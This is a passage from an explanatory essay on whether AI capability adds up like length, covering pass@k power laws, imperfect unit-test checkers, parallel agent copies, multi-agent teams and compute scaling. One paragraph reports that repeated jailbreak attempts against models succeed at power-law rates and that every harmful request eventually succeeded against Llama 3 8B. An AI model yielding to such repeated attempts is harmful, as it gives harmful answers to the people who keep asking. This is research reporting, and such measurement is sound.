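The best-known early evidence on repeated attempts comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that later systems have long surpassed. One of its benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems that programmers had reported in public software projects, with unit tests as the checker. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt.

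The weaker model overtook a stronger system by making more attempts, as the Archimedean condition requires, but it improved far more slowly than addition would predict. The last column assumes that every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Expected if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 29.6% | 57.9% |
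| 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |

The negative log of the failure rate for the whole set was only 4.7 times as high with 250 attempts as with one, because the problems differ in difficulty. The first attempt solves many of the easy ones, so later attempts can add little there. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, a 2026 paper on automated security testing, states the general result that treating every task as having average difficulty overstates how much repeated attempts will cover, even if the attempts on each task are independent.

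How slow the growth is depends on the hardest tasks. Brown and colleagues found that, for many models and benchmarks,

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. This is the logarithm of the *success* rate, so it falls towards zero as coverage approaches 1, and near that end it almost equals the share of tasks still unsolved. A quantity that falls in proportion to a fixed power of k follows a power law.

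The result is puzzling, because on any single task the chance of failure after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential decay on every task can produce a power law for the average. The average failure rate is

∫ (1 − p)^k · D(p) dp,

where D(p) describes how common tasks with success chance p are. After many attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k, and the failures come almost entirely from tasks with p near or below 1/k. If D(p) behaves like C · p^(b − 1) for small p, the share of tasks below 1/k is (C/b) · k^(−b), which is already a power law.

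The exact calculation uses the fact that (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk) for small p. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short version of the derivation, substituting z = pk to move all the dependence on k outside the integral. This leaves C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is constant for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if very hard tasks are common in just this way.

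If a set of tasks has success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Four attempts therefore solve 80% of the tasks, compared with 94% if every task had a success chance of one half. Getting the failure rate down to 1% takes 99 attempts when the chances are evenly spread and 7 when they are all one half.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data, which had 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The models came from Pythia, a family of small research models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the averages across problems followed power laws, with an exponent b of 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million weights) and 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for halving a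 quantity that follows a power law. It takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about 36 times as many for the smallest Pythia model and 6.5 times for the largest. On a single problem, halving the failure rate always takes the same number of extra attempts, however many have already been made.

An exception supports the explanation. When other researchers repeatedly tried to trick models into answering harmful requests, their success rate followed a power law against most models but rose faster against Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded against this model within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard cases to slow the rise in the average success rate.

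The fitted curves for mathematics also show why an attempt by one model isn't worth a fixed number of attempts by another on a set of tasks. Ten attempts by the 12-billion-weight Pythia model give the same coverage as about 37 by the one-billion-weight model. But 1,000 attempts by the larger model match about 8,200 by the smaller, rather than the 3,700 or so that would match if attempts added up.

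The ranking of two models can also change with the number of attempts. Suppose A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while B has a 40% chance on every task. A leads by 50% to 40% with one attempt per task, but B leads by 64% to 50% with two. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports similar reversals in real models. It compares models before and after training that rewards answers a checker accepts, using 1,060 new competition problems. In two pairs with 1.5 billion weights per model, the trained model led on one attempt, but the original overtook it as attempts increased. Two pairs with 7 billion weights per model showed no reliable reversal, though in one of them the trained model's lead of 3.7 percentage points had vanished by 128 attempts. Reversals are therefore not universal, but as with voting, even one is incompatible with addition.

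Coverage after a few attempts per task also doesn't determine coverage after more attempts. As with voting, a model that solves half of a set of tasks with one attempt each might have an even chance on every task or always solve the same half. A second attempt would raise coverage to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) extends the point to any number of attempts, showing that results from n attempts per task leave coverage beyond n partly undetermined, however many tasks the test contains. Forecasts from fitted curves therefore depend on an assumption about the hardest tasks.

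The same uncertainty affects the Archimedean condition. Every Pythia model failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with 10,000 attempts at each. *When More Sampling Hurts* treats some tasks as outside a model's reach, however many attempts it makes. But Brown and colleagues observe that a model that gives every possible text some chance, however small, would eventually solve every problem. Failures alone cannot show which view is right for a particular problem, because a model with a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt would fail 10,000 times in a row about 90% of the time.

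### Pooled systems as sets of solved tasks

So far the pooled attempts have mostly come from copies of one model. Now suppose that different systems pool their attempts, and that each system either always or never solves a given task. We can then represent each system by the set of tasks it solves, and two systems together solve the union of their sets.

Suppose A and C each solve tasks 1, 2 and 3, and B solves tasks 4 and 5. A solves more tasks than B, but A pooled with C still solves only three, while B pooled with C solves all five. Adding C to both sides reverses the order, so monotonicity fails. Changing the scores cannot fix this as long as a system that solves more tasks gets a higher score. An additive score f would need both f(A) > f(B) and f(A) + f(C) < f(B) + f(C), which is impossible.

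The number of tasks in a union is

|A ∪ C| = |A| + |C| − |A ∩ C|,

where the last term counts the tasks that both systems solve. The two counts add only if that overlap is empty. Probability has the same restriction, which measurement theory handles with a partial operation.

Capability might be additive in that limited sense, but the usual theory of such partial operations has a condition that sets of tasks do not meet. Luce and Suppes require that if a and b can be joined, then any c no greater than a can be joined to any d no greater than b. A and B above have no task in common, so they can be joined. A system that solves tasks 1 and 2 is no greater than A, and a system that solves only task 1 is no greater than B, but these two systems cannot be joined because both solve task 1. Probability theory needs an adapted version of the axioms for the same reason.

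A standard sequence also can't be built this way, because each step must come from joining another equal thing. Two identical copies solve the same tasks, so the union of what they solve is no larger than what either solves alone (the operation is idempotent). Equal steps would require different systems that each solve the same number of tasks, with no tasks in common. On a test with 100 tasks, a system that solves 30 could have at most two such partners, so the sequence would end after three systems and would only have counted tasks.

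Copies add nothing here, although repeated attempts by one model did add on a single task. Successes overlap in both cases. Two independent attempts with a 20% chance each produce at least one success 36% of the time, rather than 40%, because both succeed 4% of the time. For independent attempts at one task, the overlap is always the product of the two chances, and the logarithm corrects for it exactly. Across different tasks, the overlap between two systems can be anything from nothing to the whole of the smaller set. It depends on which tasks each system solves, so it can't be calculated from their scores.

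Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, collected attempts from all the systems on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. If an ideal checker had picked out a correct attempt wherever there was one, the pool would have solved 98.9% of the tasks. This figure applies to that particular collection of systems, and adding another copy of any of them would hardly change it.

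### When the checker makes mistakes

All of this depends on the checker, and for most mathematics problems stated in words, no program can recognise a correct answer without already knowing it. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem instead of 100, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to choose one final answer for each problem, by majority vote or with models trained to score answers. The best method's success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so even with 10,000 attempts it chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems that had a correct one.

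Unit tests are an imperfect checker: they catch many faulty programs but pass others, which are called false positives. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much false positives matter on two benchmarks of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much longer set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. In one example, a model had to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its program also cut off the decimals, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

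Let r be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability

r / (r + f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

Stroebl and colleagues also give rough figures for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models they tested. It solved 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which made up 58% of the set, and 13% on hard ones, while the tests rejected three quarters of its wrong programs. With these figures, a single attempt is right 56% of the time. Unlimited attempts raise accuracy to 96% on the easy tasks but only 37% on the hard ones, or about 72% overall. No number of attempts would therefore let it match a stronger model that is right 75% of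 the time on its first attempt. The Archimedean condition fails, and here we can prove it from how the operation works.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced false positives more often, so the models that most needed extra attempts had the lowest limits on accuracy. Even with unlimited attempts, several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time. When false positives carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often small. With a penalty four times the benefit of a correct program, none of the four models in that comparison gained from more than five attempts. Easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

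These experiments covered only short programs and human-written tests. Better tests would raise the ceiling, and a proof checker that accepts no false proofs avoids the problem altogether.

An imperfect checker can even make joining non-commutative, meaning that the order of the models matters. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests catch all its errors. A weak model is right 20% of the time, gives a wrong answer that passes the tests 20% of the time, and fails the tests otherwise. If the strong model goes first, the pair is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If the weak model goes first, the probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, because its false positives end the search before the strong model is tried. The pair then does worse than the strong model alone.

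Checkers have improved since then. In July 2026, Kwok and colleagues used a language model to compare attempts and choose the best, which requires no tests. Using three criteria combined, the model chose the successful attempt over the failed one in 78.3% of pairs from Terminal-Bench. Their full system solved 86.5% of the benchmark's tasks, the best result they knew of. An ideal checker choosing from the leaderboard's pooled attempts would have scored 12 points higher.

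## Parallel copies working on one job

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once. Suppose the copies share a queue of software bug reports, and each report needs only one copy to resolve it. If one copy resolves 5 reports a day, two copies resolve 10. Here, the joining operation is having two systems work through the same queue, and the attribute that adds up is *throughput*, the amount of work finished per unit of time.

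As long as the queue doesn't run out, throughput meets the same conditions as rod length. The order and grouping of the systems make no difference, every system that closes any tickets raises the total, and enough slow systems together close more tickets than a fast one. "Twice the throughput" therefore has the same kind of meaning as "twice as long".

Adding copies increases throughput but not capability. Suppose the queue holds 100 tickets, of which the model can close 60 and can never close the other 40. One copy finishes the 60 in 12 days and two copies finish them in 6, but 40 tickets stay open either way. Another model might close only one ticket a day, a fifth of the first model's throughput, but eventually close all 100, which no number of copies of the first model can do. As with Campbell's sacks of potatoes, joining increases quantity without changing quality.

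Throughput also gives no fixed ratio between different models. One model might close 6 small tickets or 1 large one in a day, while another might close 4 small or 2 large. The first is one and a half times as fast as the second on small tickets and half as fast on large ones. Two copies of a single model are twice as fast as one copy on every kind of ticket, but that ratio only reflects the number of copies and doesn't measure the model.

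### How the task decides what joining does

Tickets are an easy case because nobody has to combine the results. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks, partly by how the group's result depends on its members' results. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe three of his types, and *Task performance*, a university course page, adds a fourth. The table applies them to two members whose separate results are 6 and 4, and then to two identical members. In the last row, the numbers are the members' estimates of a quantity.

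| Type of task | Example | Group's result | 6 and 4 | 6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Pulling a weight | Sum | 10 | 12 |
| Disjunctive | Choosing one solution to a problem | Best member | 6 | 6 |
| Conjunctive | Climbing on one rope | Weakest member | 4 | 6 |
| Compensatory | Averaging estimates | Average | 5 | 6 |

The members are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the task. Identical copies gain only on the additive task, because the other three rules give a group of equal members the same score as one member alone.

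If copies succeed on some occasions and fail on others, extra copies help on a disjunctive task by adding attempts, as long as somebody can recognise the right answer, which people often fail to do. In a 1954 study of three-man US Air Force crews, groups rejected the correct solution in about one case in ten when it came from the pilot, but in a third of cases when it came from the lower-ranking gunner. On a conjunctive task, extra copies reduce the chance of success. If each of ten copies does its part correctly 90% of the time, all ten do so only 35% of the time.

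Steiner also distinguished divisible tasks, which a group can split into subtasks, from unitary ones, where everyone must do the same thing. Dividing a task can change how the members' results combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of a climbing party whose stronger members go ahead over a difficult passage, fix ropes and help the others up. The party then does better than its weakest member could alone.

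Even on additive tasks, groups usually achieve less than the sum of what their members could do alone. In experiments published in 1913, Max Ringelmann found that each person pulled less weight on average as the group grew, and later work traced most of the loss to people not pulling at the same moment. Groups that brainstorm together also produce fewer ideas than the same number of people in separate rooms, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. Experimenters count an idea once even if several people have it, so when ideas overlap, the total for people in separate rooms is also less than the sum of their individual counts.

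### Work that only one copy can do at a time

Many jobs are partly divisible. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the indivisible part limits the benefit of extra processors, and the same arithmetic applies to copies of a model. Let s be the share of a job that only one copy can do at a time, and suppose that n copies divide the rest evenly. If one copy needs one unit of time for the whole job, n copies need s + (1 − s)/n, so the speed-up is

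S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

In a ten-hour job with one serial hour, s is 0.1. Sixteen copies need that hour plus 9/16 of an hour, which makes them 6.4 times as fast as one. The speed-up is 8.8 with 64 copies and 9.9 with a thousand, and it can never exceed 10 because the serial hour remains. A single worker eleven times as fast as one copy would finish in 55 minutes, which no number of copies could match, so the Archimedean condition fails.

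One can recover an additive quantity by solving the equation for n:

n = (1 − s)S / (1 − sS).

For a speed-up of 6.4, this formula gives 16, the number of copies. Like the negative log failure rate, the result is additive within one job but changes from job to job. It also gives no value for the faster worker, because the formula breaks down once S reaches 10.

Mixing fast and slow workers breaks monotonicity too. A double-speed worker finishes the ten-hour job alone in 5 hours. Two ordinary workers need 5½, one hour for the serial part and 4½ for the rest. If another double-speed worker joins each side, that worker does the serial part in half an hour. Each team then does the remaining nine hours of work at four times the ordinary speed, so the two teams tie at 2¾ hours.

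### When copies repeat each other's work

Copies can also waste effort by doing the same thing. Economists who study research account for this with an exponent that Charles Jones added to a well-known model of economic growth in 1995. If L researchers work in a field, the rate at which they produce new ideas is proportional to L^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, nobody duplicates anyone else's work. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce twice the output, and a hundred times as many produce ten times the output. When λ is between 0 and 1, each added researcher increases output by less than the one before, but output has no ceiling, unlike the speed-up in Amdahl's law.

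This rule satisfies the conditions for addition, though output doesn't add. With λ = 0.5, a team that produces 3 results a month and a team that produces 4 would together produce √(3² + 4²) = 5. The squares of their outputs add, like the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. But the square of a team's output is proportional to its number of researchers, so what's being added is again headcount.

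The exponent also holds only for a given division of labour. If the two teams worked in unrelated fields, they would produce 7 results together rather than 5. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes duplicated work among AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in repeated steps with tools such as web search. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent divides a question among several subagents. In one case, a subagent explored the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic attributed such duplication to vague instructions, and addressed it by having the lead agent give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries. The amount of duplication thus depends on how the team is organised as well as on its size.

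### Teams compared with single agents

Anthropic reports that a team led by its model Claude Opus 4, with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent failed after searching for them one after another.

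But the comparison did not control for the number of tokens used (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from the extra compute.

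Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove that difference. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions in every condition. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had a leader but also allowed messages between the other agents. The table gives average success rates on three of the benchmarks.

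| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |

In finance, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed a merger's effect on operations. The game tasks were sequential. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. On average across all six benchmarks, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

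It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues give the same average of 4,800 tokens per trial for every arrangement. Single agents and centralised teams also succeeded about equally often overall, in 46.6% and 46.3% of trials, so they should have had about the same number of successes per token. Yet Kim and colleagues report three times as many for single agents. If the teams used more tokens, their losses on planning are more striking, but the extra compute could explain some of their gain in finance. The software results are also noisy, with only 20 problems per condition, and newer models may coordinate better than those in the study.

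In the finance results, Google's and Anthropic's single agents had the same average score, 28.0%, but Google's centralised teams scored 74.0% and Anthropic's 63.6%. If performance were additive, agents with equal scores would form teams with equal scores when combined in the same way.

### Software built by many copies

Benchmark tasks are fairly short. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a much longer job. Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The copies had no leader. Each claimed a piece of work by writing a small file named after that piece, which kept two copies from starting on the same one. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

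At first the work was easy to share, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents began to compile Linux, a large operating system, which was a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the agents' compiler had miscompiled something in its share, so different agents could now find different bugs in different files. In Steiner's terms, Carlini had turned a unitary task into a divisible one, which made extra copies useful again even though the agents and the goal hadn't changed.

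After two weeks of work, the 16 agents still could not do some parts of the job. Linux starts up on ordinary PCs in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it handed this stage to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other limitations but did not fully succeed, partly because new features kept breaking old ones. When he had set earlier models the same project, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The agents got further with a better model, though Carlini didn't test whether a bigger team of an older model could also have compiled a large project.

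A larger project followed a few months later. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies worked at once, and one engineer monitored them. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this by having engineers do the translation. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025.

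The job suited parallel work unusually well. The original consisted of 1,448 files, and an existing set of tests with over a million checks could show whether the new version behaved like the old. But the first attempt at full scale went wrong after about two minutes, when the copies began to undo one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands responsible, split the copies into four groups of 16, and gave each group its own working copy of the code. When the translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the copies treated them as a queue and divided them up, much like the tickets.

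Some of the work still had to be done in sequence. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any copy wrote code, and then tried them on three files. A slow search by one copy could freeze the disk for all the others for minutes. Near the end, two days of work reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23, but getting every test to pass on Linux alone took another day and a half. The finished version had 19 known new faults, all since fixed.

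### What an organisation can do that one copy cannot

These projects are the best evidence for an opposing view, that a large enough organisation is more capable, not just faster. Anthropic argues that people have become only somewhat more intelligent over the last 100,000 years, while societies have become vastly more capable through coordination, and that "groups of agents can accomplish far more" than individuals. A familiar example is a piano that four people can lift together but none of them could lift alone, however long they tried.

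Agents have a similar limit, since a model can take in only so much text at once. Several agents can each read a different part of a large subject and pass on a summary. Separate agents can also check one another more independently. In Sumner's project, two reviewers looked at each piece of code without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that would have released the same memory twice, a serious fault that the Rust compiler had not caught.

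How much this proves depends on what counts as a single copy. One copy could write some code, clear its working memory and then review the code. By taking every role in turn, it could in principle do all the work of Sumner's 64 copies in at most 64 times 11 days, or about two years. The organisation's advantage over a copy that may restart and keep notes is mostly speed, but it can be more capable than a copy limited to one continuous session, as the finance results suggest. The organisation also matters when there is a deadline, since one copy could not finish in 11 days.

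*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes growth by adding agents or roles from growth by giving agents new capabilities. It compares agent systems with firms, which can become either more or less efficient as they grow.

Even if an organisation can do something that none of its members can, its gain is not additive. Each of the four people scores 0 at lifting the piano, so their scores add up to 0, but the group scores 1. The forces that people exert do add together, and the piano rises when the total exceeds its weight. Nobody has identified a counterpart of force for AI agents. Throughput is an obvious candidate, but if it played that role, enough copies could complete any task, just as enough people could lift any piano that they could all get hold of.

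Associativity is doubtful too, because the result can depend on how the copies are grouped. Suppose two copies write code and two review it. If each writer is paired with a reviewer, they produce two pieces of checked code. If the writers form one pair and the reviewers the other, the writers' code goes unchecked and the reviewers have nothing to check, unless the pairs exchange work. Grouping also affects how many agents need to communicate with each other. If 16 agents all exchange messages, 120 pairs must communicate. If they work in four groups of four and only the leaders talk across groups, 30 pairs must communicate.

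The arrangement also affects measured performance. On the Minecraft tasks, Kim and colleagues' teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6% with the same models, depending on how the agents communicated. In a smaller experiment on web research, they mixed strong and weak models from the same company. With Anthropic's models, a centralised team with strong subagents scored 0.42 with a weak leader but 0.32 with a strong one. A stronger leader did not lower the score with OpenAI's or Google's models.

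Adding copies can lower performance even when their arrangement stays the same. Kim and colleagues tried teams of one, three, five, seven and nine agents, and those built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, did best with seven and worse with nine. Larger teams can also use more tokens per agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

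## Adding compute

A team of copies uses more compute than a single copy, and compute is an extensive quantity. Two training runs of 10²² operations each use 2 × 10²² in total, so "twice the compute" is as meaningful as "twice as long".

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses additivity in connection with resources, which might add up across subtasks or modules, or might combine by some other known function. Perrier puts training time, energy consumption and parameter count (the number of weights in a model) on ratio scales, but not capability. A leaderboard only ranks models. A capability score that a statistical model estimates from test answers would be on an interval scale, because its zero is arbitrary.

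### Pooling budgets and pooling models

Two companies that each plan to use 10²² operations for training can pool their compute and train one model with 2 × 10²². Once each has trained its own model, they can let the two models vote, pool the models' attempts or, if the designs match, average their weights, but none of these produces the model they could have trained with the pooled compute. Similarly, two models with 7 billion weights each have 14 billion in total, but they do not form a single 14-billion-weight model.

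A larger compute budget usually calls for a larger network as well as more training. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs to play the board games Connect Four and Pentago, and found that the best network size grew as compute to the power of about 0.62. Combining two equal budgets therefore calls for a network about one and a half times as large as the best one for either budget alone, so neither smaller run would have produced it. A company can use new compute to train a finished model further, but this adds compute to one model and does not join two.

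We could instead define the joining on paper, with a ∘ b as the model we would get by training with the compute of a and b combined. This works for models that share one training recipe (the network design, the data and the training method), as long as more compute always gives a better model. The additive scale is then training compute.

The definition fails when recipes differ, because it adds the compute used in training, and equally capable models can take different amounts to train. Suppose an old recipe with 10²³ operations and a new recipe with 10²² produce equally capable models. Suppose we then join each of them to a third model trained with 10²² operations, and use each pair's combined compute on the new recipe. The first pair has 11 × 10²² operations and the second has 2 × 10²², so the first pair yields the better model. Joining two equally capable models to the same third model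 has given unequal results, which violates monotonicity.

### What one doubling buys

Researchers usually describe the return on compute in terms of *loss*. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Part of the loss is irreducible, since no predictor can foresee every word. The remainder, the reducible loss L, tends to follow a power law in training compute C:

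L = A · C^(−α),

where A and α are positive constants. Doubling C multiplies L by 2^(−α), whatever the starting point. If α is 0.05, this factor is 0.966, so the reducible loss falls by about 3.4%. The next doubling removes 3.4% of what is left. After ten doublings, which take about a thousand times the original compute, 71% of the reducible loss remains.

Measured exponents vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for small language models. It also cites 0.154 from an influential 2022 study, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

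| Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss per doubling | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times as much |
| 0.093 | 6.2% | about 1,700 times as much |
| 0.154 | 10.1% | about 90 times as much |

Inverting the curve gives an additive quantity, because L^(−1/α) is proportional to C and doubles when compute doubles. As with the formula for parallel copies, this only recovers the input, and the ratio it gives between two models depends on the curve's exponent. A model with half the reducible loss of another would rate 90 times as high with an exponent of 0.154 and 1,700 times as high with 0.093.

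Even "half the reducible loss" is uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from the total loss. With that value, two models with total losses of 2.9 and 2.4 have reducible losses of 1.0 and 0.5. If the true value were 1.7, the reducible losses would be 1.2 and 0.7, so the first would be about 1.7 times the second instead of twice.

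Loss also doesn't directly measure how well models do what people want. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with an idealised calculation. Suppose an answer has T tokens, all of which must be right, and a model with loss L per token gets each one right independently with probability e^(−L). The chance of a correct answer is then e^(−LT). The table shows how this chance changes if the loss on such answers halves from 0.01 to 0.005.

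| Tokens in the answer | Correct at a loss of 0.01 | Correct at a loss of 0.005 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 95.1% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 36.8% | 60.7% | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 0.67% | 148 |

The same improvement in loss barely changes the success rate on short answers but multiplies it by 148 on long ones. It does roughly halve the error rate on short answers, from 9.5% to 4.9%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that, with the exponent of 0.154, this improvement takes about 90 times the training compute.

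Real answers are less tidy than this, because many questions have several acceptable wordings and one wrong token may matter far more than another. Loss can also be a poor guide to how performance grows. Neumann and Gros found that their networks' loss on positions labelled by a game-solving program was a poor predictor of the growth in playing strength.

### Intelligence as a logarithm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered a rule for capability itself in *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025. A model's intelligence, he wrote, "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it, chiefly training compute, data and the compute used to run it. He gave no unit for intelligence, but we can still work out what doubling would do. If

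I = k · ln R,

where R is the amount of resources and k is a constant, then doubling R adds k · ln 2 to I, however large R already is. Doubling I, on the other hand, requires squaring R, because ln R² = 2 ln R.

The result of squaring R depends on its unit. If R is 10²⁴ operations, its square is 10⁴⁸. Someone who counts in trillions of operations would write the same R as 10¹², whose square is 10²⁴ trillion, or 10³⁶ operations. The two calculations therefore differ by a factor of a trillion in how many operations would make the model twice as intelligent. Changing the unit of R adds a constant to its logarithm, which moves the zero of I, so Altman's rule puts intelligence on an interval scale. A hundredfold increase in resources adds twice as much intelligence as a tenfold increase in any unit, but whether one model is twice as intelligent as another depends on the unit chosen.

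Some evidence supports a rule of this shape. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied how five fields had gained from faster computers. With each tenfold increase in compute, weather forecasts three days ahead improved by about a third of a degree, and protein-structure predictions improved by 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They conclude that linear improvements need exponential increases in compute.

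However, whether growth looks logarithmic depends partly on the measure. Altman also claims in his essay that the social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". Even if value grew only exponentially, as e^(mI) for some constant m, it would equal R^(mk). Each doubling of resources would then multiply value by the same factor, while adding the same amount to intelligence.

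### Two games in three

The best evidence for treating capability as additive in compute comes from Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their own two sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game only by playing against itself. He then had 2,800 snapshots from these training runs play one another, with 1,024 games per pair.

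Jones expressed the results as Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Among the best players at each level of compute, ten times the training compute added about 500 points. In Jones's simpler summary, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three.

A very simple model gives the same figure. Jones credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with pointing it out. One player draws n₁ random numbers and the other draws n₂, all independently and from the same continuous distribution, and whoever has the highest number wins. Ties have probability zero. Nothing distinguishes any of the n₁ + n₂ numbers from the others in advance, so each has the same chance, 1/(n₁ + n₂), of being the highest. The first player holds n₁ of them and therefore wins with probability

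n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

With twice as many draws as the opponent, this is 2n/(2n + n) = 2/3.

In this model, joining players means pooling their draws, and their odds of winning add. Against an opponent with one draw, a player with three draws has odds of 3 to 1 and a player with four has odds of 4 to 1. Together they have seven draws and odds of 7 to 1. The order and grouping of the players don't matter. Two equal players together beat either one alone two times in three, and enough weak players together become favourites against any strong one. A player with twice as many draws has twice the odds against every opponent.

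The model also avoids the problem with repeated attempts, where the ratio between two systems changed from task to task. Suppose a task is to draw at least one number above some threshold x, and let F(x) be the chance that a single draw falls below it. A player with n draws fails with probability F(x)^n, so the negative log failure rate is −n · ln F(x). The ratio of these values for two players is n₁/n₂ at every threshold, so it is the same for easy and hard tasks. If AI systems worked like this, "twice as capable" would have a meaning very close to that of "twice as long".

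Does Hex work like this? Jones speculates that each player may have a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. But he says that the evidence so far only allows him to call the match serendipity. The match is also approximate. At 500 points per tenfold increase, doubling the compute is worth 151 points, which gives an expected score of 70%. Neumann and Gros restate Jones's results as a power law,

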